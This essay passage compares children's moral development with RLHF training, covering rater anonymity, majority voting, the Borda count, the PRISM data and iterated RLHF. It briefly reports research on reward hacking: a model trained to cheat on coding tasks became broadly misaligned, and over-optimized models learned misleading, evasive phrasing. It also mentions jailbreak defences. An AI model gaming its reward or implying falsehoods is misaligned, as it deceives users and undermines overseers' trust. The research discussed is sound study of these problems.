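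Two of her studies followed families from infancy until the children were about four and a half and looked for the steps in between. *Pathways to conscience* (Kochanska, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied mothers, and *Mother-Child and Father-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation in the First 2 Years* (Kochanska, Aksan and colleagues, 2008) studied both parents in 102 families. In the table, "power assertion" means getting one's way by force, threats or harsh commands.

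| | Study of 2005 | Study of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship observed at | 9, 14 and 22 months | 7, 15 and 25 months |
| Possible steps in between | At 33 months: enjoyment of the mother's company, committed compliance, the mother's power assertion | At 38 months: the parent's power assertion, the child's view of herself |
| Outcomes | Guilt at 45 months; moral conduct and moral thinking at 56 months | Internalization and self-regulation at 52 months |
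| Steps the data supported | Enjoyment, for conduct and thinking; committed compliance, for conduct; no step for guilt, which the relationship predicted directly | Less power assertion by mothers, for both outcomes; no step for fathers |

The studies disagree about power assertion. In the 2005 study, it explained nothing further once the researchers had allowed for the child's enjoyment and willing compliance. In the 2008 study, it fully explained the link between a responsive relationship with the mother and internalization. But the 2008 analysis left out enjoyment and willing compliance, so power assertion may have stood in for them, since a mother has little reason to threaten a toddler who cooperates gladly. A responsive relationship with the father predicted self-regulation, but power assertion didn't explain that link, even though children whose fathers used more of it did worse on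 both self-regulation and internalization.

A good relationship in infancy predicts conscience years later, but nobody has settled how. When a study supports a step in a proposed explanation, that means only that the correlations fit the explanation, and the effect may still be weak.

Attachment, a related but separate measure, gives weaker results. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* (Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier studies. In one American study, mothers of more securely attached four-year-olds reported that their children followed rules more, but the link between security and leaving forbidden toys alone was only marginally significant. In another, by Kochanska's own group, security at 14 months did not predict internalization at six years.

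Heikamp and colleagues then studied 82 German kindergarten children. Mothers reported both how securely attached their child was and how well the child followed rules, so a fond mother could have rated both highly. The children also played a computer game in which they pressed a button when a car appeared, unless a red traffic light told them to hold back. Securely attached children were better at holding back, and children who were better at holding back followed rules more. Perhaps security gives a child more self-control, which would help her keep any rule, whether or not she cares about what it protects.

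Warmth may also matter more to some children than to others. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of early conduct problems, reports a finding by Kochanska and colleagues about children with callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt or concern for other people. A responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later conduct problems among children high in these traits, but not among those low in them. An average over all children could hide this difference.

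### Experiments on what parents do

Researchers can't tell from correlations alone whether warm parents make children cooperative or cooperative children are easier to be warm to. They can find out through experiments in which they tell randomly chosen parents to behave in a particular way. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 such experiments. It measured effects in standard deviations of compliance, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

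Putting a disobedient child in time-out raised compliance by 1.57 standard deviations, and ignoring the child for a few minutes raised it by 0.88. Telling the child off raised it by 0.72, but this was statistically significant only when observers' and parents' measures were combined. Praising the child for complying raised it by 0.20, which could easily have been due to chance.

These results are only weak evidence against warmth, even though the unpleasant methods worked and praise had no clear effect. The margin of error for praise runs from a reduction of 1.18 to an increase of 1.59, so praise could be very harmful or as good as time-out. Praise is also only a small part of warmth. As Leijten and colleagues note, measures of warmth usually include sensitivity to what the child needs and affection that doesn't depend on her behaviour, and none of these comparisons isolated either.

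Nearly all the experiments took place in a single session, and none followed children for more than several weeks. They measured whether a child did as she was told. Kochanska found that children could obey without behaving any differently when alone, so a time-out might get a child to tidy her room without teaching her anything about tidiness.

The results could even support the importance of warmth. Time-out and ignoring both briefly cut a child off from her parent, and the researchers suggest that they work because she wants the contact back. Some therapists have long taught parents to build the relationship before they teach them discipline, on the theory that losing a parent's attention matters more to a child who values it. Too few experiments combine the two for anyone to know whether this order helps.

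### Genes, siblings and the rest of the correlation

Even if a warm parent's child really is honest, the parent may have passed on honesty through genes rather than warmth. Parents share both a home and half their genes with their children, and Balbona, Kim and Keller (2022) explain in *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* why the effects are hard to separate. Kochanska studied ordinary families, so her correlations mix genetic and environmental influences.

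Twins offer a way round this. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share half on average. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

genetic share = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

shared-environment share = 2r_DZ − r_MZ

Suppose honesty correlates at 0.6 between identical twins and at 0.4 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 of the differences between people in honesty, and the environment that twins share, including their parents' general style, accounts for (2 × 0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, plus measurement error.

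In *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood*, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) estimated how much genes and shared environment contributed to differences in children's kindness and helpfulness, as rated by their parents. At age two, the shared environment accounted for 47% of the differences on average. By age seven it accounted for 3%, while the genetic share had risen from 32% to 61%. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found a similar change at a later age in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*. Twins' political attitudes reflected their shared home throughout adolescence, but genetic influence became sizeable in their early twenties among those who had left their parents' house. If these results carry over to moral values, much of what looks like internalization in a twelve-year-old may depend on still living with the people who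 hold the values.

This doesn't make parents unimportant, because the better a parent adjusts to each child, the less of the parent's influence a twin study will attribute to the shared environment. Suppose the father of the six-year-old had twins and was gentle with the timid one and firm with the bold one. His efforts would make the twins differ in some ways, so they would hardly register as shared environment. If timidity is partly genetic, some of his influence would count as genetic. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* describes parents responding this way to heritable differences between their children. *Genetics of Parenting* reports that parents feel more alike about identical twins than about fraternal ones, so a child's genes partly determine how much warmth she receives.

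Identical twins may also copy each other more than fraternal twins do, which inflates the estimated genetic share. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, found a clear case in American earnings data. The part of a person's pay that depends on which firm employs them seemed substantially heritable until the researchers removed twins who worked at the same firm. Twins who talk about politics or religion with each other could inflate heritability estimates for values in the same way.

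On this evidence, warmth contributes to passing on values, but how much is uncertain. The Baby Homes research is still better evidence that care matters, because nobody there was raising their own genetic child, although it measured social skills rather than conscience.

### Noddings's case for years with one teacher

The philosopher Nel Noddings, a former school mathematics teacher, gave other reasons for lasting relationships between teachers and pupils. In *Caring* (1984) and *The Challenge to Care in Schools* (1992), she divides moral education into four parts: modelling, practice, dialogue and confirmation. Modelling means that the teacher shows what caring is by caring for the pupil, and practice means that the pupil gets to care for others. Dialogue and confirmation are harder to provide when teacher and pupil have little time together.

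Noddings uses "dialogue" to mean a conversation whose outcome neither side has fixed beforehand, so a teacher who already knows where the discussion must end is only explaining. Confirmation means telling someone who has done wrong the best motive that could truthfully explain the act. The father might say to his daughter, "You were frightened, and you didn't mean your brother to get the blame." This shows her a better version of herself that she can recognise and try to live up to. The father has to know her to do this, because a flattering guess that is wrong will teach her that he doesn't understand or can be fooled. This is why Noddings wanted teachers and pupils to stay together for several years, provided both agreed.

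The evidence that dialogue influences children's values is stronger than the evidence that it needs a relationship lasting years. Li and Tomasello (2022) had 129 children aged four to five and a half discuss with a puppet how to share things fairly. The puppet either agreed or disagreed with the child, and either asked for reasons or didn't. Children whose puppet agreed and didn't ask for reasons later insisted on equal shares whatever the circumstances. Those whose puppet disagreed or asked for reasons shifted towards shares that took the circumstances into account. The puppet was a new acquaintance and the training was brief, so even a stranger can evidently make a child think by asking for reasons.

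Confirmation fits Noddings's argument more closely, because a puppet could hardly have said what a particular child was afraid of. Nobody seems to have isolated confirmation in an experiment. The finding that a second year with the same teacher raises test scores very slightly doesn't undermine her proposal, because she wasn't trying to raise test scores.

RLHF contains neither dialogue nor confirmation, since the model can't object to a rater's verdict and the verdict doesn't include an account of what the model might have been trying to do. It's also unclear whether it makes sense to attribute a best motive to a model. A developer could write one into a training example, but if the model had no such motive, this would be closer to instruction than to confirmation.

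### Proposals to bring care into AI

Some writers now describe training AI as a kind of care. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises two of them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that looking after someone takes its own form of intelligence, aimed at helping another agent become independent instead of producing a fixed result. Brian Christian, a writer on AI, traces a progression from hand-written behaviour to designed rewards, then to learning from demonstrations and from people's preferences. He thinks training is becoming more like caregiving, because developers, like parents, want an agent that can act by itself in a changing world. He also expects that capable AI systems will one day look after us in turn.

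Christian holds that caring for someone often means going against what they want at the moment for their own good. Rousse builds on this, arguing that present systems cater to people when they should care for them. He also argues that people form their values by talking, making commitments and looking after things together, and that values are not finished objects a developer can collect. If he is right, a comparison between two answers records a value at one moment but omits the activity that produced it.

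The parallel with parenthood is stronger for aims than for methods. A parent and a developer may both want an independent agent, but a contractor comparing two answers on her screen isn't looking after the model, even though the field has moved away from hand-written rules. Rousse's criteria concern whether a finished system supports its users' ability to care, not how to train one.

Rousse also concedes that caring is morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its business. A model that cared deeply could care about the wrong things, so care can't replace the choice of values. A carer who overrides people's wishes for their own good also needs some protection against being wrong about what is good for them. Rousse mentions accountability and respect for autonomy as constraints but leaves their details open.

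A more basic objection, which Rousse quotes from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn". For Noddings, a caring relation is complete only when the person cared for receives the care. If nothing in a model can receive it, a developer's warmth will affect the model only through the text it learns from. Warmth might still improve that text, but a cold developer who wrote the same text would get the same result.

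Relationships with AI also carry risks for people. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that regulators should pay attention to bonds between people and chatbots whether or not the chatbot is conscious. They write about the moral standing of machines rather than how machines are trained, but their examples are relevant to any plan to recruit affectionate human teachers. Users of the companion app Replika reported dependence and grief, and a later study found that the company's changes to the chatbot's personality had harmed users' mental health. A teacher who became attached to a model would face the same loss whenever the developer replaced it.

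Kochanska's results suggest looking for particular effects of warmth rather than warmth itself. One effect, willing compliance, has no obvious counterpart in model training, but another, less use of force, may have one. The psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that a child whose parents rely on force tends to attribute her good behaviour to the threat, while a child who hears how her act affected someone can attribute the same behaviour to concern for that person.

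Something similar can happen in training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, rewarded a model for cheating on programming tasks and found that it became misaligned in other ways too. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was no warmer, but the explanation of the behaviour had changed. A developer can provide such an explanation in a line of text, as a patient parent does in conversation.

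### Sources that a language model learns to believe

Selective trust has a closer counterpart in models than warmth does. The usual preference data doesn't label the rater, but ordinary text often carries signs of its source, such as a newspaper's name or a web address. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn to take in more from a good source than from a bad one.

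Their design resembles the one with the two teachers. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and gave a language model "definitions", such as that xyz is Cleopatra. Each definition began with either a reliable or an unreliable tag, both random strings of six characters. The model also saw questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers fitted the person named in the definition only if it had the reliable tag. This stage corresponds to the film with the spoon.

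The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without any questions or answers. Nothing in the new material showed whether a definition was true. Yet when they tested the model with questions about the new aliases, it had learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag. For example, it was more likely to answer as though an alias stood for Darwin if the definition saying so had that tag. The differences were small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases.

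They also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model absorbed the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones, even though it had seen answers that contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. It had learned to rely on the source's record more than on evidence about the particular claim. This is sensible on average, but it also means that a pupil can pick up a trusted teacher's rare mistakes.

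One result doesn't fit the idea of trust well. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions under a brand-new tag than with those under the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and it didn't recur when they trained the model on all the data at once. On that test, the model may have learned to discount an unreliable source without learning to trust a reliable one more than an unfamiliar one.

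A five-year-old can say which teacher was wrong, but the model probably wasn't using a memory like that. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it read a question, to detect which tag had introduced the alias. With the word order of the main experiment, the classifier did no better than chance. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so models can retain information about the source, but the preference for the reliable tag didn't seem to require it.

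Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. The researchers' preferred explanation is that, by the end of the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag pushed the parameters in a direction more like that of the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. They measured this similarity on definitions the model hadn't yet trained on, and it was higher for the reliable tag. They don't know what causes it.

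Remembering who said what matters if a source later turns out to be bad. Someone who finds out that a friend has been lying for years can go back over what the friend told her. A learner that let the source affect how much it absorbed, but kept no record of who said what, can only be warier of what it is told from then on.

The effect appeared in several families of language model and in a network trained on images. It grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters. All of these experiments used artificial data, but later work has moved closer to real training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that models remember more from useful documents when each begins with a fixed marker, such as a website's name. Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put web addresses in front of ordinary training documents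 and removed them towards the end of training. With this method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters needed a third less data to match standard training. Both findings concern how efficiently models learn, and neither shows that the models came to believe trustworthy sources over untrustworthy ones.

In the experiments, a source counted as reliable if the rest of the data agreed with it. That standard would cause a problem with moral claims that it doesn't with aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory could earn trust this way if enough other text supported it. A model could also come to distrust a source that is right. In a collection of writing from a slaveholding society, an abolitionist's pamphlets would contradict most of the other texts, so a model that judged sources by agreement would learn to take in less of what the abolitionist wrote. Children could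 make the same mistake, since the five-year-olds favoured whichever teacher agreed with what they already knew.

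## One known teacher or many unnamed raters

The number of teachers a learner has is separate from whether she knows them. A six-year-old may learn from her father, two grandmothers and a schoolteacher, all of whom she knows, while a pupil on a correspondence course may have every essay marked by the same unnamed person. Preference data usually come from many unnamed raters, so it is easy to mistake the effects of anonymity for the effects of having many raters, or the reverse.

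A learner with many teachers has no single standard, since the father and the grandmothers may disagree about white lies, but she is protected from any one person's mistakes. If she doesn't know who gave each verdict, she can't give more weight to whoever has been more reliable, or discount everything from someone who turns out to have been careless. When two verdicts conflict, she can't tell whether two people disagree or one person has changed their mind.

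A developer can avoid these losses without knowing raters' names. If the data link each choice to a rater number, the developer can still work out which raters are consistent and which disagree with each other.

### What a majority gets right

Suppose one teacher is right about 80% of moral questions, while five raters are each right about 70% and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

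10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. Five mediocre raters therefore beat one good teacher. Three would not, because their majority is right only 78% of the time, while the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If the members are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than they are. When each of five raters is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time.

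A majority vote helps less when raters make the same errors. Suppose that on 27% of questions, all five raters follow the same misleading cue, such as the length of an answer, so that they are all right or all wrong together. On those questions, the majority is right only as often as one rater, 70% of the time. Overall, the majority is then right 80% of the time, no better than the teacher, and even a million raters couldn't do better than 92%. Raters who work from the same guidelines and practise on the same examples probably share many such cues.

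Anonymity reduces accuracy more when some judges are much more reliable than others. If the teacher joins the five raters and all six vote without names, with a coin toss to break ties, the group is right 86% of the time. If everyone knows which vote is the teacher's, the best rule is to follow her unless at least four of the five raters disagree. This is right 88% of the time, only two percentage points more. But in a group with one person who is right 95% of the time and four who guess, the unnamed majority is right only 67% of the time, while anyone who knew which person was reliable could follow that person and be right 95% of the time.

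Developers don't always have several raters vote on each prompt. According to a dataset comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, only one person judged each prompt in Anthropic's 2022 data. The averaging happens in the reward model, which learns from different people's verdicts on similar prompts. If one rater clicks the wrong button when judging a note to an employer, verdicts on other notes will outweigh hers. This should work well for slips of attention, but a rare kind of moral case may have only one or two verdicts, too few to outweigh a mistake.

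### Children who hear several adults

Preschoolers also give weight to how many people agree. In *Going With the Flow* (2009), Kathleen Corriveau, Maria Fusaro and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds a group of adults picking out the object that went with an unfamiliar name. All but one of the adults pointed to the same object, and the children tended to side with them. Then everyone left except the dissenter and one member of the majority, who continued to disagree about new objects. The children still preferred the adult from the majority, whose earlier agreement with the others made her more credible even after they had left. A learner that receives pooled verdicts couldn't do the same, because it has no record of who dissented.

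Older preschoolers can also tell when a majority deserves less weight. In *Does the Majority Always Know Best?*, Shiri Einav (2014) gave four- to six-year-olds conflicting claims about what hidden drawings showed. Five- and six-year-olds followed the majority when the lone dissenter had no special knowledge, but followed the dissenter when he had drawn the pictures himself. This is the better rule from the example with one expert and four guessers, and the children could apply it only because they knew which speaker was the artist.

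People can go along with a majority without believing it. In *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (2010), Corriveau and Harris asked children which of three lines was longest after several adults had chosen a wrong one. Some children repeated the adults' answer, but when they needed a long strip for a practical task, they relied on what they saw. In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (2011), Haun and Tomasello found that four-year-olds conformed to other children more when answering in public than in private. In Kelman's terms, a crowd can produce compliance as well as internalization.

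These experiments concern names, drawings and lines, where the adults could be right or wrong. For moral claims, Han and Harris found that one adult was enough to sway children of the same age. Nobody seems to have tested whether a value lasts longer when a child hears it from several adults she knows. Adults also struggle to notice when people who agree are relying on the same source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) found that people trusted several reports based on one source about as much as several reports based on separate sources.

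### When raters want different things

The majority calculation assumes that each question has a right answer and that disagreement is error. *Cultivating Pluralism* gives an example where this assumption seems wrong. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply, A, and 40% prefer the religious reply, B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that fit this split differ by

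r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The difference is 0.41 whether the 40% would hardly notice the secular reply or would find it cold in the worst week of their lives, because each rater could say which reply she preferred but not how much it mattered.

The last step of RLHF can turn this modest majority into near-unanimity. The best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r/β), where π₀ is the earlier model, r is the reward, and β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. Suppose the earlier model gave each reply half the time. If β is 1, the new model will give the secular reply 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it will give the secular reply 98% of the time.

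### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the criterion she was told to apply. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited data and raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda count comes from a voting rule, and here it is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the other answers.

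This can surprise a developer. For example, B might mention faith only briefly, while a third reply to the grieving user is a full prayer. The 60% like the secular reply best, then the brief mention, then the prayer. The 40% like the brief mention best, then the prayer, then the secular reply.

| Reply | Wins against secular | Wins against brief mention | Wins against prayer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
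| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief mention of faith | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Full prayer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the brief mention highest, although most raters like the secular reply best. One could defend this as a good compromise, because nobody ranks the brief mention last. But the secular reply would have scored highest without the prayer, so the outcome depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

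Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the prayer to the brief mention, the brief mention's average would fall to 40% and the secular reply would win. A paid rater who doesn't know what the data are for is unlikely to try this, but a motivated group of volunteers might.

Their main example concerns students who ask a chatbot about paying for college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit by 1 unit for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model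 scores mentioning it 1.39 lower.

The result isn't always this bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, preference learning usually ranks answers by their average benefit. In other cases, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from any number of comparisons alone. Giving extra weight to strong feelings is also risky, because a few fanatics could then outweigh everyone else.

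Their proposed response, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something outside the data affects the raters' judgments. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion for each pair. In one version of the method, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed.

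They then used the ranges to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the share to 13% in the more successful version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

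This experiment mixed criteria rather than people with different values. If it had mixed people, a wide range would show that verdicts conflict but not whose they are. One person who wavers could widen the range as much as two who firmly disagree. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know which verdicts came from the same rater.

### What PRISM and later data show about disagreement

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating has a code that distinguishes the person who gave it from other raters and links to a survey of their background and values.

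Survey participants agreed much more about how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent or helpful than about how important it was for a model to be aligned with their values. Average ratings for the first three qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants might have rated models differently only because they asked about different things, so Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of people who had asked nearly the same question. One group of 14, half of them religious, had all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when people asked the same question.

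No model satisfied everyone. In the US sample, people who saw the most popular model's answer beside answers from three random competitors chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance but less than half. A model that was better on average could also be worse for some groups. When 100 white Americans chose the model, the population was better off on average than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off.

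Keeping a record of raters' identities doesn't help if the answers they choose from are too alike. A rater who wants a religious reply, for example, can't show this by choosing among four secular ones. *Cultivating Pluralism* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries and a comparison with 21 models. The models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time.

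To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the figure from 15% to 60%. They also tested whether models could then learn particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred answers. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on ordinary answers did little better than chance. Raters who pick from a fixed list depend on whoever wrote it, unlike a father who knows his daughter and can suggest something she hasn't thought of.

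### Reward models for individuals and groups

Once ratings carry a code identifying the rater, a developer can fit a model to each rater. In the workshop paper *PEBS*, Raj (2026) did this for 1,394 people in PRISM. He kept one shared reward model but fitted a separate line for each person, a·r + b, to convert the model's score r into that person's rating. A generous rater has a high b, and one who uses the whole scale has a high a.

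Most people gave too few ratings to estimate their line well, so Raj moved each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

w = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty about this rater. For b, suppose τ² is 100 and V is 400 divided by the number of ratings. Someone who has given one rating gets a weight of 0.2, someone with four gets 0.5, and someone with 36 gets 0.9. If a newcomer's first rating is 20 points higher than expected, the method treats her as 4 points more generous than average.

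This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Adjusting b alone produced most of the gain, so the method mainly corrected for how generously each person marks. Its accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3%. Stretching or shifting somebody's scale can't change the order of their scores, so the grieving user's religious readers would still see the secular reply ranked first.

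Raj also tested whether a developer could use demographic groups instead of individuals. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably linked to how generously people marked, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Even an individual code is of little use if the person soon leaves, because the method did better than a single line for everyone only once it had at least five ratings per person. With three, it did worse.

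Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and retrain two models. He reports that accuracy on people whose ratings were not used in training rose by about 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for the other. If other researchers can reproduce this, distinguishing between raters would improve the data for everyone, including people with no recorded ratings.

Modelling each group separately may recover more of what pooling loses, because two groups can rank the same answers in opposite orders. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst served. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a small experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF paper on film reviews, in which the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked short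 ones. MaxMin-RLHF still served the minority badly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data, because a reward model fitted to few people is inaccurate.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's data to learn what qualities an answer can have, such as politeness or brevity, and use each group's data only to learn how much that group cares about each quality. They report that their method wins up to 20% more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF. The developer must know which raters belong together, though, and Raj's results suggest demographics may be a poor guide to that, at least for how people use a rating scale. Serving the worst-off group first is also a moral choice, because it would protect low-income students who need to hear about grants but could equally protect people who prefer insulting answers.

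### Three reasons to ask a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Anonymity isn't equally harmful in each.

A rater who extends the designers' judgment is like a babysitter who enforces the parents' bedtime even if she disagrees with it. If she gets it wrong, the parents can overrule her, and her opinion gives them no reason to reconsider the bedtime. The model loses little by not knowing which rater gave a judgment, since all raters are supposed to give the same one. The developer still needs to track who gave each judgment so that it can retrain or drop raters who depart from its view.

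Raters may give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. For a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, Coyne thinks a majority verdict may be defensible on Condorcet's reasoning. But anonymity is a defect here if some raters know much more than others. Coyne adds that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how something will harm them. If the women in Peter's housing cooperative had objected anonymously, Peter might have joined a majority against them.

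For a community's opinion, such as whether a song lyric is offensive, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, because the developer wants to know how opinion is split. The make-up of the group matters more than the raters' names. If 40% of raters found a lyric offensive, that figure means little without knowing what kinds of people were asked.

A rater with authority matters because of the people she represents. Coyne imagines a "mini-legislature" chosen at random from the population, whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. Anonymity might protect members from pressure, as a secret ballot protects voters, but the public would need to know how the developer chose them. The developer also couldn't dismiss members for disagreeing with it, as it could with raters who extend its judgment. Coyne warns that a company may keep control while claiming that the public decided, and so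 appear less responsible for any harm.

Coyne would therefore vary the procedure with the question. A developer could choose a chatbot's tone itself, ask experts about medicine, and let a representative group decide how the chatbot should handle political controversies. For a moral question, the right procedure depends partly on whether the question has an answer independent of what anyone believes. If it does, raters can supply evidence about that answer. If it doesn't, and reasonable people persistently disagree, Coyne thinks that only the designers' judgment or a representative group's authority can settle the question.

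Raters often don't know which role they have. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told them to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne notes that a rater could judge this by company policy, her community's standards or her own. In the fever example, one rater might reject the invented illness because she thinks the company would, and another because she thinks lying is wrong. Giving each rater a code would show that different people made these choices, but not that they had applied different standards.

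## Repeated rounds of feedback and long-term users

A developer can collect all its comparisons before training a model, or it can return to raters after each stretch of training and ask them to judge the model's new answers. Returning to raters seems like an obvious way to give the model a teacher who responds to its progress. A developer can also learn from the model's users, some of whom talk to it every day. Repeated rating and user feedback both bring training closer to what the six-year-old's father does, though in different ways, and user feedback has its own danger.

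### Iterated RLHF, round by round

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how RLHF is repeated in rounds. The first round is ordinary RLHF, with raters comparing pairs of answers from the starting model. In the next round, raters compare pairs from the updated model, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices and uses it to train the model again. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran this cycle about once a week in 2022.

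The developer has to decide whether to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far or only the latest ones, and whether to continue training the current policy or start again from the starting model.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Feedback is on-policy if the current model wrote the answers being judged. Training is online if new data keep arriving, and offline if the dataset is fixed. A developer that kept buying new comparisons of answers from another company's chatbot would be training online, but the feedback would be off-policy because it would never correct the mistakes in its own model's answers.

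### Why fixed comparisons go stale

Suppose an assistant invents an illness in half its notes to employers, and raters compare 5,000 of these false notes with honest requests for leave. After training, it invents an illness in one note in a thousand, so the comparisons now mostly correct a mistake it rarely makes. But it has started to write "Owing to circumstances beyond my control, I can't come in", which leads the boss to assume an emergency without quite claiming one. No rater has seen a sentence like this. The reward model may score it highly because, like the honest requests, it mentions no illness, and training will then make it more common.

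Researchers call this over-optimization: the policy's score keeps rising while the quality that the score was supposed to measure falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could check what the "raters" would think of any answer. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

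R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the policy's distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of the logarithm in RLHF's penalty for drifting. If a is 3 and b is 1, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 55 and is back to zero at about 403. The reward model used in training would show no such decline.

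Wolf and colleagues used the same method to test whether further rounds prevent the decline. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters and judged answers to 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy moved past a KL of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances with every approach they tested for combining data and reward models. But some over-optimization remained, and most approaches improved little after the third round.

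The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons so far. By the fourth round, that meant four times as much data as in the first, so the gain could have come from quantity alone. The version trained on only the newest comparisons is a better test of whether recency matters, because it had no more data than the first round. It also avoided the collapse. Judgments of the policy's current behavior therefore seem more useful than the same number of judgments of its past behavior.

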